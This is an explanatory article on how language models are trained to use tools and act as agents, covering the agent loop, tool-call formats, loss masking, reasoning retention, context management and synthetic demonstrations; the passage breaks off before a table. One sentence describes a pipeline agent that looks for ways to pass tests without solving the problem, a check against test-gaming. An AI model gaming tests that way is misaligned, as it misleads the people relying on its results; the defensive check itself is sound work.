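# Training Language Models to Use Tools and Act in Environments

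## What a tool-using language model does and how it is trained

A tool-using language model can write both text for a person to read and requests for a computer program to carry out, such as a web search, a terminal command or a file edit. When the program returns each result to the model and the model continues until the task is done, the two together form an agent. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way.

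A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each coded as an integer) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that the tokens that actually came next in a large body of text receive high probability. It does this by lowering the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over the text.

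This exercise stores a great deal of knowledge in the weights, but Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* gives two examples of requests that the weights alone cannot meet. If a user asks who the president is today, the model answers from text older than its training cut-off, though one search would find the current answer. When asked to rename the papers in a folder by date and move them elsewhere, the model can at best describe the job.

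### The agent loop

The harness closes both gaps. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and tracks the state of the work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex runs the cycle.

The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools (each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts) and the user's request. The model continues this text, often with some reasoning first, and ends with either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The harness executes the call, commonly inside a sandbox (an isolated container or virtual machine), and appends the output, called an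 observation, to the prompt. It then runs the model again on the longer text. This cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a call, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

For example, a user might ask the model to fix a problem in a code repository where one of the tests fails. The repository contains a file, `stats.py`, with a function that averages a list of numbers.

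1. The model calls the terminal tool to run the tests. The observation is an error report: the test passed in an empty list, and the line that divides the sum by the number of items tried to divide by zero.
2. The model calls the editing tool to change that line so that an empty list gives zero, as the test expects. The observation confirms the edit.
3. The model runs the tests again. The observation shows that they all pass.

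The model then writes a short message about the change, and the loop stops. The full record, from the request to the closing message, is a trajectory. Most real repairs are longer. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training repair agents, sorts their actions into navigating the repository, editing files and executing commands. This repair needed no navigation because the error report gave the file and the line.

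### The loop as a decision process

To train an agent on its own attempts, researchers must define precisely what it sees, what it does and what counts as success. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) does this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

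The state $z_t$ is everything true of the environment at step $t$: the file system, the source code, the running processes. The agent never sees it whole. It takes an action $a_t$, which is the text the model writes at that step, including any reasoning and the tool call. The environment moves to a new state with probability $T(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$ and emits an observation $o_{t+1}$, typically the command's output and error messages. The first observation, $o_0$, is the task description. Since the state is hidden, the agent has to act on the history $h_t$, which begins with the task description and grows by one action and one observation at every step:

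$$h_0 = (o_0), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action after a given history, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. An action is a string of tokens, so its probability is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k}).$$

This equation defines a policy over actions in terms of the language model's token probabilities, so the network doesn't have to change for the model to act. Training can raise or lower the probability of an action by adjusting the probabilities of its tokens.

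The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, $G(\tau) = \sum_t R(z_t, a_t)$. The general formalism also has a discount factor $\gamma$, which can make later rewards count for less. In the repair agent of Golubev and colleagues, every reward before the end is zero, and the last is 1 if the finished patch passes a validation test suite and 0 otherwise. In the `stats.py` example, the passing tests after the third call are an observation, not a reward, because the reward comes from a check after the agent has finished. The two can disagree. For example, some other file may rely on the old division error, and that dependence would be part of the state even though it never appeared in the history.

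One-shot question answering is a limiting case. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey, set the two side by side in roughly these terms:

| | One-shot answer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | A single fixed prompt | Changes as the agent acts; only partly visible |
| Action | One complete response | Text or a tool call, at each of many steps |
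| What follows an action | The episode ends | The environment responds, not always predictably |
| Reward | One score for the response | A score at the end, sometimes with scores for progress |

Golubev and colleagues accept that a one-shot answer also takes many steps, one per token, but they call this case degenerate because the environment returns nothing between tokens. They cite SWE-RL, an earlier system in which the model repaired software by writing a complete patch in a single pass. Such a model cannot run the tests and respond to the results.

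This difference affects training. A trajectory mixes tokens written by the model with tokens returned by the environment, and trainers normally exclude the environment's tokens from the loss so that the model does not learn to imitate tool output. A single success or failure at the end must also provide the training signal for dozens of earlier actions, some useful and some not.

### The stages of training

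Developers build such a policy in stages. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a typical sequence.

Pre-training is next-token prediction on a very large corpus. GLM-5 was pre-trained on 27 trillion tokens, with code and reasoning given priority early on. Pre-training gives a model knowledge that an agent uses, such as what a division error means and how Python handles an empty list, but little experience of acting. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) reports that pre-training corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, and that training sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens are too short to hold a whole repository.

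Mid-training continues next-token prediction on longer and more carefully chosen material: complete repositories, histories of code changes, build logs and some agent trajectories. It gets the model used to long contexts and to the way software changes over time. The GLM-5 Team used this stage to extend the context from 4,000 to 200,000 tokens. Singhal and colleagues measured its effect by giving a model the same fine-tuning with and without 500 billion tokens of mid-training. Mid-training raised the score from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues whose solutions are checked by running tests, and from 55.8% to 62.8% on a multilingual version. In a smaller run, most of the gain disappeared when they left out the agent trajectories, although these made up only about a tenth of the data.

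Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce chosen demonstrations token by token. For an agent, these demonstrations show how to write a valid tool call, which tool to use in each situation and when to stop. Reinforcement learning (RL) then lets the model make its own attempts and raises the probability of the behaviour that scored well, so the model learns from its results instead of from matching a demonstration.

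Golubev and colleagues measured these two contributions separately by following one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, through both stages. It initially solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, and its main problem was badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 trajectories whose patches passed the tests, and fine-tuned the model on those. This raised its score to about 20%, and RL then raised it to 39%. These scores are low by 2026 standards (the larger of NVIDIA's two models reaches 74.3% after mid-training and SFT, before any RL). Singhal and colleagues observed, as several other groups had, that a very long SFT stage can reduce what a model later gains from RL, which is one of their reasons for moving some of the learning into mid-training.

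The last stage, merging, combines skills that developers trained separately, so that one model can repair code, search the web and hold a conversation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialists for different domains, each trained with fine-tuning and then RL. On-policy distillation replaced the mixed RL stage used for the previous DeepSeek model. In this method, a student model generates its own attempts and learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on them. The GLM-5 Team trained one model with reasoning, agentic and general RL in turn, and used a similar form of distillation to keep the model from losing what it had learned in earlier stages.

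### From WebGPT to reinforcement learning in environments

Several of these ingredients were in place by 2021. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the current page and its progress so far, and issued one command from a short list: search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage, or finish. Pre-training had not taught GPT-3 these commands, so the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser. They also trained a reward model to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. Choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers worked better than RL against the reward model. Human judges preferred the chosen answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the RL model's answers.

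In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted Google's PaLM-540B without changing its weights. The prompt contained a handful of worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions and observations. They define a thought as an action that changes the context but not the environment. On Fever, a fact-checking benchmark, the method scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for actions without thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, it scored slightly lower than reasoning alone.

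*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) challenged the claim that ReAct's gains come from interleaving thought and action. It attributed performance on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text-based household game, to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but a weaker one to the format, which, as Lambert notes, every modern agent still uses and is now trained to use.

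Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, looked for a way to teach tool use with only a few human demonstrations per tool. They prompted a model with 6.7 billion parameters to insert possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and three other tools into ordinary web text, executed the calls, and kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict. For a call at position $i$, they computed a weighted loss over the tokens that came next,

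$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j \ge i} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1}),$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is whatever they placed in front of the text and the weights $w$ fall to zero after five tokens. $L_i^+$ is the loss when $\mathbf{z}$ contains the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the lower of two losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result, so a call earns no credit for a hint in its own wording. A call stayed in the data only if $L_i^- - L_i^+$ reached a set threshold. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, a question-answering call that returned "6,853 km" lowered the loss by 2.08. A calculator call that divided 85 patients by 23, in a passage where 23 was a percentage, raised it by 0.02.

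After fine-tuning on the surviving calls, the model scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, while the much larger GPT-3 scored 14.0%. But the method sampled every call independently, so the data contained no examples of one call building on the result of another, which the repair of `stats.py` requires. The selection rule is also a poor fit for actions that change something, since a file edit can be correct without helping to predict any existing text.

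In 2025 developers turned to RL in environments that actually execute the agent's calls. In April OpenAI (2025) introduced o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained through RL to use tools and to reason about when to use them. In May OpenAI (2025) described codex-1, a version of o3 that it had trained to perform the repair loop at full scale, using RL on real coding tasks to teach it to run tests repeatedly until they passed. In August Golubev and colleagues showed that a group outside the largest laboratories could apply the approach to a model it had downloaded.

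### Open-weight and fully open models

That last experiment was possible because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run them in any harness and train them further. GLM-5 is also open-weight. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and logs. Lambert gives two examples of work that goes beyond weights: TMax, a family of small models for terminal tasks with public code, data and models, and OpenThoughts-Agent, an open pipeline for producing agent training data, with about 100,000 trajectories.

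Outsiders who have only a model's weights can measure what it does, but they cannot check whether its training data contained the test problems. Nor can they repeat its training with one part removed to see which stage produced a given skill. Technical reports provide only some of the missing information. Singhal and colleagues found that reports that describe mid-training rarely explain how developers built, filtered and weighted the data.

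## How tool calls are written and what stays in the context

A model generates a tool call as text, like the rest of its output. The harness has to find that text, extract the arguments and insert the result into the context in the same position and format as in training. Developers therefore choose a format before training and keep using it afterwards.

### From messages to tokens

A harness stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system (the general instructions), user, assistant (the model) or tool. A chat template is the rule for joining these messages into the single sequence of tokens the model takes as input. It marks the start and end of each message with special tokens, vocabulary entries that developers reserve for this purpose and that ordinary text normally does not produce. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team, 2026), Meta's report on an agent model for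 personal computers, describes a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, of which 2,048 are special.

The system message usually contains a tool schema, which lists the available tools and the type of each argument. In a sample prompt for Muse Glimmer, the terminal tool has one required argument, a string called `cmd`, and its description gives a 120-second time limit. Because the schema is part of the prompt, a developer can add a tool without retraining the model.

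The model writes its tool calls in a call block, which ends with a closing marker. The harness returns the output in a result block, which is a message in the tool role. One call block can hold several calls, which the harness can run at the same time if no call depends on another's result. In the `stats.py` example, the model could read the file while the tests ran, but it could not write the edit before the error report arrived. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax encourages parallel calls during RL by giving an attempt more reward if it finishes quickly relative to a reference time. An attempt also loses some reward for badly formatted calls.

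### JSON and XML-like calls

Many harnesses use JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Suppose that the repository is in a folder named `data tools`. The first call of the repair, which runs the tests, then looks like this:

```json
{"name": "terminal",
 "arguments": {"command": "cd \"/work/data tools\" && python -m pytest"}}
```

The terminal needs quotation marks around the folder's name because the name contains a space. JSON uses the same character to end a string, so the model must escape each inner quotation mark by putting a backslash before it. If the model leaves out the first backslash, the string ends right after `cd` and the rest of the line is not valid JSON, so the harness cannot read the call and no tests run.

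Line breaks need escaping too. The second call might replace one line of Python with three, and JSON does not allow a real line break inside a string. The model has to write the new code on one line:

```json
"    if not values:\n        return 0\n    return sum(values) / len(values)"
```

If the code contains a backslash, the model must double it, so `print("done\n")` becomes `print(\"done\\n\")`. Writing only one backslash before the `n` can do more harm than an unreadable call, because the JSON is still valid. The harness then writes a line break into the middle of a Python string, and the file no longer runs.

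An XML-like format avoids this by putting the argument between tags:

```xml
<call tool="terminal">
<argument name="command">cd "/work/data tools" && python -m pytest</argument>
</call>
```

The harness takes everything between the argument tags literally, so the model writes the command as a person would type it. (Strict XML would require escapes for the two ampersands. This format borrows only the tags.)

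*DeepSeek-V4* introduced a schema of this kind, with a dedicated special token inside the tags. The token presumably keeps a similar tag in a source file from ending the call early. The model writes strings as they are and all other types, such as numbers and lists, in JSON. Each argument has a label showing which format it uses, so the harness can tell the text "10" from the number 10. DeepSeek says it made the change because the XML-based format reduced escaping failures and tool-call errors in its experiments. It gives no error rates for either format, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Muse Glimmer uses much the same arrangement, with tool schemas in JSON and calls in tags.

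Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, measured how much damage missing escapes can do. Each of their 56 tasks requires one terminal command, often with awkward characters, and a program checks the resulting files exactly. They took commands that models had already written and pasted them into a JSON string without escaping. GPT-5.5's original commands solved all 56 tasks, but the unescaped versions solved 19. With correct escaping, the commands again solved all 56.

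That experiment removed every escape on purpose, but leading models rarely make such mistakes. When six of them wrote commands through their providers' tool-call interfaces, only 20 of 4,368 calls were invalid. But *PDE-Agents* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, needed repair code for another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which sometimes escaped its arguments twice.

An XML-like format also removes only the escaping that JSON requires. The terminal has its own escaping rules, which may apply twice to a command sent on to a remote machine. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the stored commands inside one more pair of double quotes, the success rate fell by 55 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model.

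### Which tokens the model learns from

To keep text from the environment, the user and the developer out of the loss, trainers use loss masking, which gives each token $x_k$ a mask value $m_k$ of 1 if the model wrote it and 0 otherwise:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_k m_k \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})}{\sum_k m_k}.$$

Masked tokens remain in the context $x_{<k}$. The model therefore learns to write the edit when the error report is in front of it, without learning to write the error report. In the `stats.py` example the mask falls as follows:

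| Part of the trajectory | Source | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions and tool schema | Developer | 0 |
| Request to fix the failing test | User | 0 |
| Reasoning and the call that runs the tests | Model | 1 |
| Error report | Environment | 0 |
| Reasoning and the call that edits the file | Model | 1 |
| Confirmation of the edit | Environment | 0 |
| Reasoning and the call that reruns the tests | Model | 1 |
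| Passing test results | Environment | 0 |
| Closing message | Model | 1 |

The model is trained to write the marker that closes each call, because it has to learn to stop there and let the harness run the call. A model also trained on observations might continue past the marker and invent the test results.

When a model learns from demonstrations, masking is a decision by the trainers. In RL it follows from the mathematics. In the notation of the previous section, the probability of a trajectory after the task description is

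$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The second factor is the environment's behaviour, which does not depend on the weights $\theta$. It disappears from the gradient of the logarithm, which RL uses to make a trajectory more or less likely:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The model's reasoning counts as its own text, and training on it affects performance. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a test in which a student model learned from a teacher's trajectories on web tasks. The student succeeded on 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, when trained with the teacher's full reasoning, and on 33.6% when trained without any. Cutting each block of reasoning to 500 characters lowered the success rate to 31.0%,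 perhaps because the student learned to break off in the middle of a thought.

### Whether earlier reasoning stays

In interleaved thinking, the model reasons before each call instead of planning everything at the start, so it can change its plan after each result. Developers then have to choose whether old reasoning remains in the context. If an action $a_t$ consists of reasoning $r_t$ and a call $c_t$, the two options are

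$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, r_t, c_t, o_{t+1}) \quad \text{or} \quad h_{t+1} = (h_t, c_t, o_{t+1}).$$

DeepSeek-V3.2, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4, combined the two. It kept its reasoning while it worked through tool calls, but discarded all of it when the user sent a new message. If the user in the `stats.py` example then asked for the same fix in a function for medians, the commands and outputs would still be in the context, but the model would have to work out its approach again. DeepSeek-V4 keeps all its reasoning across user messages when a conversation involves tools, because its context of one million tokens has room for it. In conversations without tools, it still discards old reasoning at each new user message.

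The distinction depends on how the harness labels its messages. Some harnesses, such as Terminus, return tool results as user messages, so the model may treat the exchange as ordinary conversation and lose its reasoning. DeepSeek recommends using the model without explicit reasoning in these harnesses.

In a post about its M2 model, MiniMax (2025) published scores with earlier reasoning kept and with it stripped out before each new step:

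| Benchmark | Kind of task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp | Difficult web searches | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | Web research | 72.0 | 66.0 |

MiniMax's later technical report describes the same kind of ablation without giving numbers and lists software engineering among the areas with the largest gains. The published figures do not support this claim, because the gain on SWE-bench Verified is the smallest of the five.

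MiniMax published the table because many applications were not sending M2's earlier reasoning back to it, partly due to a widely used OpenAI interface that had no way to do so. The table is stronger evidence for keeping M2's reasoning in the context than for keeping every agent's. MiniMax had fine-tuned M2 on trajectories with interleaved reasoning, so removing that reasoning gave the model contexts unlike those it had trained on. A fairer test would train a second model on contexts without old reasoning and compare the two.

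*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) reports the opposite result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model. On 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut token use by 63%. Nearly all of the gain came from the 20 security tasks and 20 web tasks, while coding scores stayed the same. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the average, by 5.3 points, which suggests that the scores are noisy or that the baseline run was a poor one.

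Wang and colleagues also ran more informative, controlled tests, in which they restarted the agent from fixed points within a task and changed only what remained in its context. At a point where the agent's conclusions existed only in its reasoning, deleting that reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675. After the agent had written the relevant code to disk, deleting the reasoning made no difference. This may explain why M2 lost so little on software repair, where the agent soon writes its conclusions into code, and so much in customer service, where it may never write them to a file.

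Keeping earlier reasoning in the context does not clearly help in ordinary conversation, even though there are no files or test results to record the model's conclusions. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested this with Qwen3.8-Flash and found that keeping the reasoning lowered average results in social interaction, emotional support and persuasion, but improved them in bargaining. These results are consistent with DeepSeek's decision to keep reasoning only where tools are in use.

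### When the context fills

Even when old reasoning is removed, observations accumulate until a long task reaches the model's context limit. To make room, the harness can discard old material or replace the history with a summary. Developers often call this summarizing compaction. When MiniMax tested M2.7, a later version of M2, on web search, the harness dropped all earlier replies and tool results once the context was 30% full so that the search could continue. Such policies affect benchmark scores as well as cost.

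Wang and colleagues compared several policies for what to keep in the context on 40 tasks, again using DeepSeek-V4-Flash without further training. The unmodified agent scored 67.5. A sliding window of size 5, which keeps only the most recent part of the history, lowered the score to 56.4 and raised token use by 56%, probably because the agent had to repeat work. A window of size 20 scored 68.7. Periodic summaries scored 70.2 at an interval of five and 60.5 at an interval of three. With so few tasks, differences of two or three points mean little, but the short window clearly hurt performance.

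Some developers train for these conditions. MiniMax treats context management as part of the RL environment. Each training sample pairs the context exactly as the model received it at one step with the text the model wrote in response. If the harness had shortened or summarised the history by then, the sample contains the shortened version. A single transcript of the whole attempt would be misleading because it would condition later tokens on material that was no longer in the context when the model wrote them. The reward still depends on the whole attempt, so success can reinforce what the model did both before and after a summary.

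The model's actions in this scheme can include explicit context-management operations, so RL can also improve how it manages its history. The training system records each request as it arrives, so the harness does not have to expose how it shortens the context. This also makes it possible to train one model across many harnesses. MiniMax reports consistent improvements from this setup but gives no figures.

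Models can fail to use information that is still in their context. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, showed models a code change and two nearly identical trajectories, and asked which trajectory supported the change. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered reliably, while open-weight models with 8 or 9 billion parameters did little better than chance. One of these smaller models scored 28.0% on SWE-bench Verified after ordinary RL, and 30.2% when training included this choice as an extra objective.

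### Programs as actions

Another way to save context is to keep most tool output out of it. The model writes a short program that calls the tools as functions, instead of issuing calls one by one. For example, to check 500 customers for unpaid invoices, the program can loop over the customers, hold their invoices in a variable and print only the names of those with unpaid invoices. Separate calls would bring every customer's invoices into the context.

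Recent models can often write tool calls as Python programs without special training. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tool-use problems. All five Anthropic models and the three newest GPT generations did at least as well with Python programs as with JSON calls, while three older GPT models did worse with Python. With JSON, models also began to omit calls when a task required too many in parallel, at about 70 for Claude Sonnet 5.

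Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProgAgent*, asked whether programs also work better than direct tool calls for training. They built 215 tasks, each with a database in four sizes, and trained three versions each of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using SFT and then RL. One version made direct calls, one wrote programs and one could do both. The programs ran in a Python session that kept its variables between steps, and only printed output entered the context.

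They then tested the models through both interfaces, whichever one the model had trained with. These are the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rates on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark with real tool servers:

| Training | Tested with direct calls | Tested with programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 3.8% |
| Direct calls | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| Programs | 41.6% | 45.6% |

Before training, the model was worse at writing programs than at making direct calls. Training on programs reversed this and also improved its direct calls more than training on direct calls did. The version that could use both forms reached 38.6%, so having both did not help. During RL, the tool output entering the program-writing model's context fell by about 20%, to under 20,000 tokens per attempt, compared with about 30,000 for direct calls.

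However, the training tasks favoured programs. Li, He and colleagues designed them around looping and combining data sources, and kept only those that a stronger model could sometimes solve by writing programs. In RL, the average reward for direct calls rose only from 0.08 to 0.15, so the model trained with direct calls had few successes to learn from. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of tasks. MCP-Atlas was not built for the study, so the improvement in direct calls there is stronger evidence.

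Programs help less when each step depends on reading the last result. On browser tasks, where the model often has to inspect a page before choosing the next click, 40.7% of the larger model's programs contained just one tool call, with no loop, condition or selective printing. Programs can also hide failures. Some tool servers return an error message without marking it as an error, and a program may process it as ordinary data. When the researchers switched off their check for such errors, the model's pass rate on LOCA-bench, which tests agents on increasingly large environments, fell from 38.3% to 34.5%.

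## Learning from recorded and synthetic demonstrations

RL can only reinforce what a model already does some of the time. If every attempt at a task fails, every reward is zero and the model gets no signal about what to change. Suppose a trainer samples 16 attempts per task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a probability of $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or 1.6%, of succeeding at least once on a given task, so it learns nothing from about 98% of its tasks. With a 20% success rate, that share falls to about 3%.

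*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. RL alone raised the model's average score on three software and terminal benchmarks from 2.7% to 3.6%. After SFT on demonstrations, the model scored 15.1%, and RL then raised that to 21.7%.

People provided the demonstrations for WebGPT, but most demonstrations now come from language models. A model can supply its own, as when Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its successful repairs, but this requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. Developers more often record a stronger model, called the teacher.

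### Which steps to imitate

The loss mask described earlier removes the environment's text from training. The team behind ROME, an agent model from Alibaba, also masks some of the demonstrator's own steps. In the notation used so far, the loss in *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's report, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\sum_t m_t\, |a_t|}, \qquad m_t = m_t^{\text{err}}\, m_t^{\text{task}},$$

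where $|a_t|$ is the number of tokens in step $t$. The factor $m_t^{\text{err}}$ is 0 if the step led to a failed tool call or an execution error, and 1 otherwise. The factor $m_t^{\text{task}}$ is 0 for steps that have no bearing on the current subtask, such as old turns that the harness has since cut.

Suppose the demonstrator in the `stats.py` example misspelled an argument, received an error and tried again. The bad call stays in the history with a mask of 0, so the model learns to respond to the error without learning to make it. This only works if errors are labeled correctly. The repair begins by running a test that fails, and if the logs recorded this as an execution failure, the mask would exclude a step that the model should learn to copy.

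### Inventing tools, users and tasks

Few recordings exist of people using thousands of different tools, so developers generate synthetic demonstrations. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a five-step pipeline for doing so.

1. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub. These follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for programs to offer tools to models. It then generated over 20,000 synthetic tools by dividing broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, into specific applications and designing tools for each.
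2. It created thousands of agents by combining different system prompts with different sets of tools.
3. It generated tasks for each agent, from simple to complex. Every task has a rubric that lists the criteria for success, the expected pattern of tool use and some checkpoints.
4. It had each agent attempt its tasks in a simulated world. A language model plays the user, with its own personality and way of writing, and a tool simulator produces the result of each call. The simulator keeps track of state, so if the agent moves a hotel booking, a later call finds the new date. It also returns occasional partial failures.
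5. A judge model compares each trajectory with the rubric, and the team keeps only those that meet the criteria.

A simulator can wrongly indicate that code works, so for programming tasks the Kimi Team adds real sandboxes that execute the code and run tests. The pipeline can generate tens of thousands of training examples. The team reports that these examples significantly improved the model's tool use but does not say by how much.

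In *Toucan* (2025), Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues used real MCP environments to produce 1.5 million examples. Real tools return the data formats and errors that an agent will encounter in use. But they are harder to use at scale, and the Kimi Team cites cost, privacy and access as its reasons for simulating tools.

The ROME team used simulated and real settings. It built an online shop from real product catalogues and generated small programs that imitate systems such as billing. Each program offers its functions as tools and stores its state as data, so a checker can inspect what the agent changed. For software tasks, one agent drafts problems from GitHub issues and code changes, a second builds a container with tests, and a third looks for ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. Several harnesses, paired with different models, then attempt the tasks that pass this check. This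 work produced 76,000 task instances and 30 billion tokens of recorded trajectories.

Filtering by a judge becomes less reliable as tasks get harder. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct trajectories and 10% of flawed ones. If the teacher succeeds on 50% of its attempts, about a tenth of the accepted trajectories are flawed. If it succeeds on only 10%, nearly half are. Tests have the same weakness. The ROME team found that a "non-negligible fraction" of its demonstrations passed their tests despite containing errors, so it applies four filters in turn: rules that reject malformed calls, a judge model, a fresh execution in a sandbox, and human inspection of a sample.

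Correct demonstrations can still be poor training data. In the ROME team's experiments, training on trajectories with long, repetitive reasoning made the model less efficient and worse at using tools. Training on reasoning examples without tools led it to repeat tool calls unnecessarily.

### Which choices in the data matter

Raoof and colleagues tested such choices one at a time in more than 100 experiments. For each option, they generated 10,000 trajectories, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them and ran the resulting model three times on each of three benchmarks. These were 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and TBLite, a set of 100 terminal tasks designed as a quick substitute for Terminal-Bench. To give the benchmarks equal weight, they ranked options by average z-score, where a z-score is the number of standard deviations an option's score is above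 or below the mean for all options.

The source of the tasks made the largest difference. The best of 95 sources was SWE-Smith, a collection of synthetic software issues, which gave 32.3% on SWE-bench Verified but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. Questions from Super User, a computer help forum, gave 13.3% and 10.9%. The worst source gave 0% and 0.4%. An equal mix of the top four sources did well on both, with 29.3% and 8.2%.

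Having a model rewrite the tasks to make them harder did not reliably help, but selecting tasks by response length did. Keeping the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses raised the average to 17.4%, from 14.1% for a random selection. The researchers treat long responses as a sign of difficulty, but keeping the tasks with the shortest responses also beat random selection, at 16.0%, so difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

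The comparison of teachers produced the most surprising result:

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst teacher of the five despite scoring highest on the benchmarks, possibly because OpenAI does not release its models' full reasoning. The web-agent experiment described earlier showed how much worse a student can perform without it. Raoof and colleagues call GLM-4.7 the best teacher, but that ranking depends on using z-scores. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 have slightly higher plain averages, and the three are too close to rank.

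The best filter for finished trajectories removed those with fewer than five turns. It gave an average of 19.9%, compared with 18.4% for removing attempts that ran out of time. The advantage remained when the researchers matched the total number of tokens, so the extra text in longer trajectories doesn't fully explain it.

They then scaled up from 10,000 trajectories. Recording more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping between about 32,000 and 100,000 trajectories. One of the four sources, a forum about the cryptocurrency Tezos, had only 997 distinct questions. Doubling the number of sources to eight made no reliable difference, and using 16 lowered every score. Rewriting the Tezos questions into more than 21,000 versions did help, although rewriting had not helped at the smaller scale, where repetition was less of a problem.

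Training on the final set of 100,000 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's average score across seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The trained model scored 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model with open training data in the comparison, averaged 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples. These scores are modest for 2026, partly because Raoof and colleagues kept an older base model so that their experiments would be comparable.

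### More demonstrations and longer ones

In October 2026, researchers at Tencent and Fudan University carried out a similar scaling test on office work. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) introduces WorkForge, a collection of about 16,700 tasks from 40 professional domains. In each task the agent has to produce something, such as a report, from a folder of real files. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on different selections of trajectories and tested it on two agent benchmarks:

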